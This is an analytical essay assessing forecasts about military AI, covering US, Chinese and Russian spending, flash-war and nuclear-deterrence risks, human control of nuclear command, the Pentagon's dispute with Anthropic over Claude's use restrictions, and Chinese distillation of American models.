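An arms race needs at least two participants, and there is much less evidence on China's spending. CSET collected 2,857 contracts for 2023 and 2024, which provide a minimum. If each was worth the average published value, they would total about $730 million, or roughly $400 million a year. This leaves out classified purchases and the salaries of the PLA's own researchers, so the real total must be higher, probably by a lot.

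In 2021 other CSET researchers estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems and equipment. That was about 0.8 percent of China's announced defence budget, close to the share Scharre reported for the United States. A reasonable range for current Chinese spending is therefore about $400 million to several billion dollars a year. The upper end is uncertain because of Chinese secrecy. China could have a programme as large as the one the Pentagon wants, but there is no public evidence of one.

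China's overall budget is easier to check against Wallace's thresholds. The announced figure grew by 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is faster than his normal rate but below his threshold for a race. The Pentagon believes China spends much more than it announces. The unannounced spending affects the growth rate only if it is growing at a different rate from the announced budget, and outsiders can't tell whether it is.

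Russia's military spending clearly meets the threshold. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it rose by 38 percent in 2024, to $149 billion. The war in Ukraine caused the increase, however, and most of the money goes to soldiers and conventional weapons. Russia classifies much of its military budget, so any figure for AI is a guess. If AI's share were 0.7 percent, as in the American military budget of 2020, Russia would have spent about $1 billion on it, but the true amount could easily be several times higher or lower. Russia's reported plans for jet drones don't narrow the estimate, since a jet drone can fly a preset route without AI.

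Fast growth in AI spending is therefore visible only in the American request. The PLA published more AI contract notices in 2024, but it may have disclosed a larger share of its contracts rather than signed more of them. China has also had little time to respond to the American request, which the Pentagon published in April 2026. Any response would be most likely to appear in Chinese budgets for 2027 and later.

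### Rivalry, Ukraine, Iran and domestic politics

Wallace's definition also requires that rivalry cause the growth. American officials gave several reasons for the request, some of which had little to do with China. When DefenseScoop asked about drones, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight "drone-on-drone" cheaply and at scale. The United States has been helping Ukraine, so copying it is learning from a partner's war rather than trying to match a rival.

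The Iran war explains more of the spending on munitions than of the spending on AI. The White House published its budget on 3 April, five weeks after the war began, which was probably too soon for the war to have shaped its request of more than $50 billion for DAWG. The war helps explain why senators later put missiles first, though.

China does influence the spending. DAWG concentrates on drones with enough range for the Pacific, which suggests that Ukraine is not the only model. An official justified the AI arsenal by citing the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The Senate appropriators listed China first among the adversaries their bill was meant to deter, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea.

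Rivalry with China explains the purpose of the American request better than its timing. The PLA had been pursuing AI for almost a decade, and there is no public evidence that its spending jumped in 2025. By early 2026, however, there was new evidence from Ukraine, Replicator had failed, and the administration wanted a record defence budget and thought it could pass much of it without Democratic votes. Domestic politics may now stop most of the increase. Many objections in Congress concern the national debt and the method of funding, and few members have argued that the United States need not compete with China. But if most members believed the country was in an urgent AI race, it would be hard to explain why they offered DAWG so little.

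### The case for calling it a race

Supporters of the term have usually been officials who wanted the United States to move faster. Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's head of research, complained in 2018 that the United States spent too little, saying there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". Will Roper, who ran Air Force purchasing, warned in 2020 of falling behind in a "digital arms race with China" and wrote that the only thing worse than fearing AI was "fearing not having it". On this view, waiting for budget evidence of a race would be foolish, because by then the other side might have an unbeatable lead.

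Spending is also a poor measure of military software. Maven is central to targeting, but it and a related network make up only 0.16 percent of the Pentagon's 2027 budget request. Companies pay for most of the development of the language models that the Pentagon uses. Scharre's point about private investment is weaker now that American forces have used a commercial model, Claude, in a targeting system. It still partly holds, because the companies earn most of their money from civilians and would have built the models anyway.

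Scharre also allowed for a looser meaning. Biologists use "arms race" for the way predators and prey keep adapting to each other, as when better camouflage favours sharper eyesight. He thought competition in the speed of warfare could come to resemble this, with each side automating more and neither gaining an advantage. This would not necessarily show up in military budgets. But if "arms race" covers every cycle of adaptation, nearly all military competition qualifies, and a forecast of one becomes much less informative.

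By Wallace's definition, the public evidence doesn't show an AI arms race among the great powers as of late 2026. If Congress approved the $84.1 billion and China responded with a comparable increase, that judgement would have to change. The evidence fits a security dilemma better, at least between the United States and China, whose armed forces study each other and design some systems to counter the other's strengths.

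Scharre has since put more weight on adoption. He had already written in 2021 that countries might be racing to adopt AI across their economies, and compared this to the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by only 7 percent in Russia. In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, he listed institutions alongside data, computing power and talent as what would decide the contest, because an armed force must be able to use AI. By that standard, the $2.3 billion requested for Maven and its network may matter more than the $54.6 billion for DAWG, since Maven is already in wide use.

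## Forecasts that AI would speed up war and unsettle nuclear deterrence

Paul Scharre found too little spending on military AI to call it an arms race, but he also warned of a competition in speed, which could be dangerous at any level of spending. Other analysts feared that AI would weaken nuclear deterrence, in which the threat of retaliation keeps a rival from attacking. These forecasts contain three separate claims:

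- Combat would become too fast for people to control.
- AI would find the hidden missiles and submarines that nuclear powers rely on to retaliate, which would tempt states to strike first.
- States would put AI into the systems they use to command nuclear weapons.

### Combat too fast for people

Some Chinese military writers expected a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decision-making. In 2017 John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain popularised a similar idea, "hyperwar". Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its rivals turned to "Terminators" that made decisions faster than humans working with machines, "even if they're bad". Scharre quotes the question in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* as a classic security dilemma. If faster decisions can win even when they are worse, each side has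 to automate in case the other does.

Scharre compares this with financial markets, where programs trade in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010 American share prices fell by several percent within minutes as programs reacted to one another, then recovered much of the loss within the hour. Scharre has called the military version of such a crash a "flash war". Suppose the United States and China both patrol the waters around Taiwan with armed drone boats. A flash war might then go like this:

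1. Each navy learns in exercises that boats lose if they wait for a human to approve return fire, so it lets them fire back on their own.
2. Neither navy can test its software against the other's, because both keep their software secret.
3. A steering fault makes a Chinese boat swerve. The software on an American boat classifies this as an attack and fires.
4. Other Chinese boats fire back, and missile batteries on the shore, which share their data, join in.
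5. When leaders in Washington and Beijing hear of the first shot, both navies have already lost vessels, and each has evidence that the other attacked. They have to negotiate while their forces are still fighting.

Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly. A regulator can impose them on every trader. The United States and China would have to agree to similar safeguards for military AI, because no authority can impose them on both governments.

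War also differs from trading in ways that should slow it down. Drone boats run out of ammunition, and reinforcements may take hours to arrive. Cyber operations are more like trading, since an attack can cross the world in less than a second and the attacker can repeat it at almost no cost.

These forecasts had no firm dates, so they can't have failed yet. In some kinds of fighting, machines already act faster than people. A missile that skims the sea at 280 metres a second and appears over the horizon 25 km away will hit a ship in about 90 seconds. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile got within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. Phalanx can detect, track and fire at a missile by itself, and the US Navy has used it since 1980, so this part of the forecast had come true long before anyone wrote about hyperwar. Scharre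 treats the defence of ships, bases and vehicles as a limited exception, and he worries that automation will spread from there to the rest of war.

Automatic defences also make mistakes quickly. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which relied heavily on automation, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three people. Those mistakes did not widen the war because the victims and the Patriot crews were on the same side.

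Defenders have more time to stop drones. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 km/h takes 20 minutes to cover 60 km, long enough for a pilot to launch an interceptor and chase it. This is consistent with Steckler's finding that every unmanned system in Ukraine still needs a human pilot. Russia's faster jet drones leave less time, so the pressure to automate interception will probably grow.

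Cyberattacks can spread much faster than governments respond to them. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released against Ukraine, spread by itself and disabled companies around the world within hours. Western governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly, and they responded with sanctions and criminal charges. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese security experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. No such incident is publicly known.

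Even in the war with Iran, where software greatly sped up American planning, officers approved the strikes.

### Whether AI has caused an escalation

No public evidence from 2023 to 2026 shows that AI started or widened a war. The closest case is the four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when India fired BrahMos supersonic cruise missiles at targets including an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that the missiles had AI-based guidance and target recognition. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

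The Arms Control Association's editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), by its director, Daryl Kimball, cites the conflict as a case of autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting attacking nuclear infrastructure. That goes beyond the public evidence, which doesn't suggest that software chose the air base. Pakistan had so little time because BrahMos flies at nearly a kilometre a second. India first tested the missile in 2001, and its speed doesn't depend on AI.

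Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argue that the episode gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI in its own nuclear response, though they do not claim that AI caused the escalation. If Pakistan does use more AI, India will have less reason to trust that a person in Pakistan has time to think, which is the kind of pressure Scharre described.

The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence against the flash war forecast. If a cyber incident had nearly provoked retaliation, neither government involved would want to reveal it. The forecasters were also mainly thinking of wars between powers with similar technology, and the great powers have not fought one another.

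### Second-strike forces

A second-strike force is the part of a nuclear arsenal that can survive an enemy's attack and retaliate. If both sides have one, neither can expect to gain by attacking first. Missiles in fixed silos are vulnerable because the enemy knows where they are and can aim accurately. The United States, China and Russia therefore keep some missiles on submarines, and China and Russia also use mobile launchers on land.

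If AI could track those submarines and launchers, one side might be tempted to destroy them in a crisis, and the other might fire first for fear of losing them. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, adds that missile defences would make the problem worse, because an attacker who destroyed most of the enemy's launchers would need to shoot down only the few remaining missiles.

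Geist and Lohn (2018), in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, examined this danger for the RAND Corporation. They held three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants, and asked what AI might do to nuclear stability by 2040. The participants included nuclear weapons experts, AI researchers and officials. They generally agreed that advanced AI could seriously weaken nuclear stability but disagreed about how. Geist and Lohn describe three groups:

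- Complacents thought the problem was too hard. Even advanced AI would lack the data to tell real launchers from decoys.
- Alarmists thought AI could expose the launchers, or that a rival might believe it could. Some would never trust an algorithm with any part of a nuclear decision.
- Subversionists expected the enemy to fool the AI. A state that could hide its launchers this way might feel safer, but a state that thought it could hide its own attack might be more willing to launch one.

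At the second workshop, a group of mostly nuclear security experts concluded that AI could track an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which knew more about how image-recognition software fails and included a prominent specialist in generating fake images, disagreed because small changes to an input can make such software detect something that isn't there.

The first workshop used imagined futures. In one, New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, collapsed. In another, China built an arsenal as large as theirs. Geist and Lohn used these futures to start discussion and did not predict them. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START expired in February 2026 with no successor and that China is still expanding its forces. These developments make the study more relevant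 now.

### Why finding a launcher is not enough

Geist and Lohn also used a RAND model of an attack on a mobile missile launcher. Even if AI gives the attacker the launcher's exact position, the launcher can drive away while the weapon is in flight. If it can drive in any direction at 30 km/h, it could be anywhere within 5 km after ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. After two minutes it could be anywhere within 1 km, an area of about 3 square kilometres. The area the weapon has to cover grows with the square of its flight time.

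In the model, a submarine-launched missile with a ten-minute flight would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton warheads, to cover one launcher. An attacker facing 100 launchers would need 300 of the larger warheads and would have to locate all the launchers at about the same time. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, and even conventional weapons might work if the flight took only a few minutes.

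AI thus helps an attacker most if its weapons are already close to the defender's mobile launchers, where the defender is likely to see them and fear an attack. Geist and Lohn suggested an agreement to keep such weapons a certain distance from the launchers, but the great powers have never made one.

The model also helps explain why they thought the perception of a threat could matter as much as the threat itself. Suppose American software can find 60 percent of China's launchers. Attacking would be reckless, because the other 40 percent could still destroy American cities. But Chinese leaders wouldn't know the true figure and might prepare for 95 percent. They could build more missiles, or plan to launch them as soon as sensors report an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous. AI could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it were far too weak to win one.

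### Submarines are still hard to find

The best recent evidence comes from *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), which assessed quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI as ways to detect submarines. It found a real improvement only from using AI to process passive sonar, which listens for a submarine without sending out a signal. The improvement is incremental and poses no meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that are currently survivable.

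That last condition matters because China's and Russia's missile submarines are less secure than America's. According to Stefanick (2025), American attack submarines can detect them more easily, so China and Russia operate them close to home. A small improvement in sonar could help much more against a submarine that is already fairly easy to hear than against a quiet one.

DW reports that an AI system in a Chinese study located submarines in about 95 percent of cases, but only in computer simulations. Real oceans have unfamiliar noises, and crews try new ways to hide. Defence Connect's *AI-powered submarine hunter demonstrates the future of allied undersea warfare* describes a demonstration by Lockheed Martin and the US Navy at a large exercise in 2026. Engineers could quickly retrain the AI on new data, which would help against an enemy who keeps changing tactics. But the account relies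 on Lockheed, and success in an exercise is much weaker evidence than finding a submarine whose crew is trying to hide in a crisis.

Forecasts with longer horizons are more pessimistic. The Australian study *Transparent Oceans?* looked as far ahead as the 2050s, and its subtitle says the task of hiding missile submarines from new sensors "may be insuperable". Sanchez's near-term finding doesn't refute that. Geist and Lohn's forecast runs to 2040, which is still 14 years away.

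Secrecy is a bigger problem here than with drones. For decades, the United States kept secret the network of seabed microphones it used to track Soviet submarines, and a navy that made a breakthrough today would have good reason to do the same. There is also no good public test of how well AI tracks nuclear missile launchers on land. Iran could still attack American forces months after the American air campaign assisted by Maven. This suggests that destroying all of a country's weapons remains very hard, although it does not directly test the ability to find nuclear launchers.

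### Fear of a first strike

Governments and their advisers already take the threat seriously, although the technology lags well behind their fears. Su and colleagues cite a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, which warns that AI and better sensors could endanger American missile submarines, the quietest in the world, and proposes adding mobile missiles on land. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote in 2018 that China and Russia increasingly feared technology for tracking their mobile launchers.

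Geist and Lohn expected this fear to change nuclear forces, and thought it already had in Russia. They believed worry about its mobile missiles had pushed Russia back towards large missiles in silos, which it might have to launch during an attack to avoid losing them. China has since built many more silos. The United States says China may be preparing to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. A retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that China could already retaliate that quickly.

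Events have moved in the direction Geist and Lohn feared, but perhaps mostly for reasons other than AI. American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons would worry Chinese planners even without AI, and President Trump's announcement in January 2025 of a much larger missile defence system gave them another reason to worry. Su and colleagues attribute much of the world's nuclear modernisation to emerging technologies such as AI, but acknowledge that AI has not yet been directly associated with the early-warning systems a launch-on-warning posture needs.

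### AI in nuclear command

The idea of machines controlling nuclear weapons is older than modern AI. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a "Dead Hand" system that would launch missiles automatically if an attack had cut off its leaders. According to Geist and Lohn, it chose a version called Perimetr, which would pass authority to officers in the field but still needed a human to act. Russian media say Perimetr still exists and uses some form of AI, but outsiders can't confirm this.

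Geist and Lohn thought the United States was unlikely to give AI direct control of launches. They expected AI to advise on nuclear decisions instead. By 2040, they suggested, it might play parts of war games better than people do, and commanders might then trust its advice as much as a human adviser's. An enemy could exploit that trust by corrupting the training data or by moving forces in a pattern the AI would misread. The AI would also have no record of a nuclear exchange to learn from, though human advisers have the same problem.

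An AI adviser could also reduce the risk of war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A more reliable system might not have reported them, and faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide. But officers may find it harder to overrule a false alarm from a system that is usually right.

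On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. China had not said this before. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the agreement did not come from concern that either country was about to hand control to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The agreement is therefore valuable mainly as a starting point.

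The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the main official statements.

| State | Statements | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In 2022, promised a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions; repeated the commitment in similar words in May 2026 | Which actions are critical, and how much software may do before a human sees the result |
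| China | In 2024, affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; in November 2025, called for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" | Whether this covers software for early warning and planning |
| Russia | In 2026, said that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons | What role software may play; Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements |

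In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, Congress also made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

A state could keep all of these promises and still rely heavily on AI. Under a system like Perimetr, the human might be a duty officer in a bunker who has lost contact with the government and knows only what the screen shows. The promises are also hard to verify, because satellite images show how many missile silos a state has but not what software a headquarters uses.

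No public evidence shows that any great power has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. It is harder to tell how much AI they use in the rest of nuclear command. Kimball writes that the United States, China and Russia are all racing to integrate it, but names no systems. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help leaders make nuclear decisions but must never make them. His statement shows American intent, which puts the United States at least at the announced stage. China and Russia have disclosed less. Some uses are fairly harmless. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists predicting when equipment will need maintenance among the potential benefits.

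In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026), Jack Shanahan, the general who directed Project Maven, argued that the debate about launch authority misses a larger danger, which is that AI could speed up decisions and distort them by "shaping what commanders believe to be true". Much of that AI would be in conventional systems, which promises about nuclear weapons do not cover. For example, an American targeting system could wrongly label a Chinese nuclear missile unit as a conventional one, and an officer could approve a strike on it. A human would have made the decision and nobody would have used a nuclear weapon, but China might think that the United States had begun to destroy its nuclear deterrent.

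Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation, much as circuit breakers halt trading. In July 2026, the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear powers were holding no active talks on how to put human control into practice. Four months later, Perry World House reported that governments had still made no formal commitment to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

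## Whether states or companies would control the technology

Companies build the most capable AI models and sell much the same product to armies, banks and students. Governments, by contrast, built the first nuclear weapons in laboratories they controlled, and they still decide who may work on new ones. Since 2017, forecasters have disagreed about which countries the private development of AI would favour and how long governments would accept it.

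### Two early forecasts

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan studied the question at Harvard's Belfer Center for the head of IARPA, the research agency of American intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2017), which shares its title with the later congressional report, they compared AI with nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. Their main predictions had no firm dates:

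- AI would change national security at least as much as each of those technologies had.
- Commercial drones would give weak states and non-state groups a cheap way to strike precisely at long range.
- Criminals would be able to buy automated versions of hacking operations that then needed skilled teams.
- Forged audio and video would become cheap and convincing enough to damage trust in many institutions.
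- Small countries with a lead in AI would become much more powerful than their populations suggest.

The prediction about drones has been fairly accurate. Ukraine now uses cheap drones to hit targets deep inside Russia, although it has a large arms industry and many of those drones may use little AI.

Allen and Chan thought governments probably could not prevent the military use of AI. In 1899 states had agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, but air forces bombed cities in the First World War. Allen and Chan expected states to find military AI just as hard to resist. They thought governments could still fund safety work, restrict particular uses by treaty, and both promote and restrain their own companies. To show the danger of failing to restrain companies, they cited the Nene jet engine, which Britain let Rolls-Royce sell to the Soviet Union in 1946. Soviet engineers copied it for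 the MiG-15, which American pilots then faced in Korea.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked at the Pentagon, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI's effect on the great powers would depend on where the important inventions came from.

If commercial firms led and armies used similar software, AI would spread quickly. Competitors copy products that sell, many researchers publish their code, and running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it. Early leads would therefore be short. Firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore might lead or follow closely, much as many countries competed in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century. As weapons became more similar in quality, armies might go back to competing on numbers.

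If the most important military uses had no civilian counterpart, rich states would keep their advantage. Horowitz's best example was software that coordinates a whole battle, which no company needs. Rivals would have to steal it or develop it themselves. Rich states would also have an advantage if the computing power needed were very expensive, even if the software were civilian.

Horowitz did not say which condition was more likely to hold, so his forecast is wrong only if one of them holds and the result he predicted for it does not follow. He also limited the forecast to narrow AI, meaning software built for one task, because he expected such software to matter most to armed forces for the next two decades. That assumption held for less than eight years, since American forces were using Claude, a general-purpose model, inside Maven by early 2026.

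### Google's exit from Maven

A month after Horowitz's article came out, it looked as if American companies might not want military work. More than 3,000 Google employees had signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff it would not renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

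Many defence officials feared that other firms would follow Google, while Chinese firms would have no such choice. Robert Work, who had signed the order creating Maven, accused the company of a double standard because it had opened an AI research centre in Beijing. He expected anything developed there to reach the Chinese military.

The refusals did not spread. Microsoft and Amazon kept bidding for military contracts, and Palantir took over much of Google's role in Maven. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement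 worth up to $200 million, and OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI won agreements with the same ceiling that summer. When the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December, Google supplied the first model.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious refusal since 2018 came from Anthropic, which was already working for the armed forces. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

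Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The restrictions were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

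Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said that other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats conflict, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

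Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The war with Iran began the following day, while Claude was still part of Maven.

The government had a reasonable argument for being in charge, since elected leaders answer for military decisions and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier for permission. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, testified that Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the limits. He also feared that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and pointed out that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor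 about Claude's use in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links that operation to the raid that captured Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic replied that it could not alter or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued the Pentagon could simply not buy the model if it was unhappy with it.

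Two federal courts reached opposite results, partly because Hegseth had used two different laws.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |
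| Main reason | The government was punishing the company for criticising it | The Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude could be unreliable in operations |
| Effect | Set aside one designation | Left the other in force |

Evidence in the California case showed that the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, while the two restrictions were already in place. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". Judge Rita Lin found this evidence hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She agreed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, but ruled that it could not ban one so broadly for its opinions.

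The appeals judges gave more weight to what happens after a model becomes outdated. Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude that the Pentagon already has, but it trains every new version, and the Pentagon needs those to keep up. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as accepting that the company had good intentions but holding that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

This is the strongest argument for the Pentagon, although it applies to every company that sells AI models. According to Lin's ruling, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

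On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November.

The dispute also tests how much control a single company has. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost the customer, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. A company can veto a military use only if nobody else sells a model that is nearly as good. In 2018, Google's employees were able to stop a contract. This time, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as the Clearinghouse's record shows, but their employers kept working with the Pentagon.

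The government also needed Anthropic. In April, less than two months after the ban, it began discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. News reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had started to deploy it. The extent of that use is not public, but it is hard to see why officials would use Anthropic's newest model at an intelligence agency if they thought any contact with the company's software was too dangerous.

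### American models in Chinese military research

Chinese researchers can learn from American models without stealing them. They use distillation, in which a powerful "teacher" model generates training material for a smaller "student":

1. The researchers send the teacher thousands of questions.
2. They keep the useful answers, often including the reasoning behind them.
3. They train a smaller model on those examples until it gives similar answers.
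4. They run the smaller model on their own computers, with no further contact with the teacher.

In a civilian example from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, then used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one, researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted a model that could handle military source code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified material, so they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks. Researchers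 at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to create training data for monitoring social media.

This is good evidence that people linked to the PLA use American models, but weaker evidence that the models have made the PLA stronger. The papers describe research, and none of these cases shows that ordinary units have a distilled system. GPT-3.5 was more than two years old when Unit 96941's paper appeared, and Haiku was the smallest model in its family. Some of the other examples don't appear to involve American models. The PLA's National University of Defence Technology, for instance, used distillation, an ordinary engineering technique, to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone.

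American and Chinese sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped China's companies. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the American government wants to restrict the practice and Chinese firms want credit for their work. The startup Moonshot has denied using distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

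Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, gives the example of Stanford researchers who produced a capable model for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama. The $600 excludes the cost of training Llama, which the Stanford team started with and improved using answers from an OpenAI model. A Chinese laboratory still needs a strong model of its own to start from, and many chips to train it.

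Chips are easier for a government to control than models. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and customs officers can seize them. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022 and announced further limits in November 2026. But a model's answers can reach anyone with an account and a way to hide their location. Allen and Chan's example of the Nene jet engine is a good comparison, except that Britain had to ship the engines.

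### The lag of open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the maker's permission. The best one in late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that Kimi was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

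Other measures also show a small gap. Elbaum cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on the Arena leaderboard had fallen from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent. Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it doesn't measure how well a model would work in a headquarters.

A three-month lead is short for an armed force. If the Pentagon met Hegseth's target of fielding new models within 30 days, it would have a new model in use for about two months before anyone could download a comparable one. Security testing that took as long as ChatGPT's could use up the whole lead. The PLA also needs time to test and install a model, and nobody outside China knows how long that takes.

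American agencies may have a longer lead than these figures suggest, because they can get models before the public does. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before making it available outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Elbaum wants the Pentagon to make this routine by placing staff inside AI companies and arranging a period of exclusive use for important new models. The companies would have to agree to delay sales, which would be expensive because rivals release new models every few weeks.

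Horowitz's forecast has held up well for general-purpose models. Commercial firms led, and China narrowed the gap to months. The drone war in Ukraine also fits the forecast, since developers there adapted free vision software and civilian parts. But his suggestion that many countries might lead has held up less well. Almost all of the best models still come from the United States and China because training them takes so much computing power, though many other countries can use them.

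Military-only systems seem to have spread more slowly, as he expected. Maven combines commercial models with classified data, links to weapons, and years of corrections by its users. A rival can't get those additions by asking Claude questions. China has no publicly known equivalent in wide use, though secrecy makes this part of the forecast harder to judge.

### Forecasts that governments would take over

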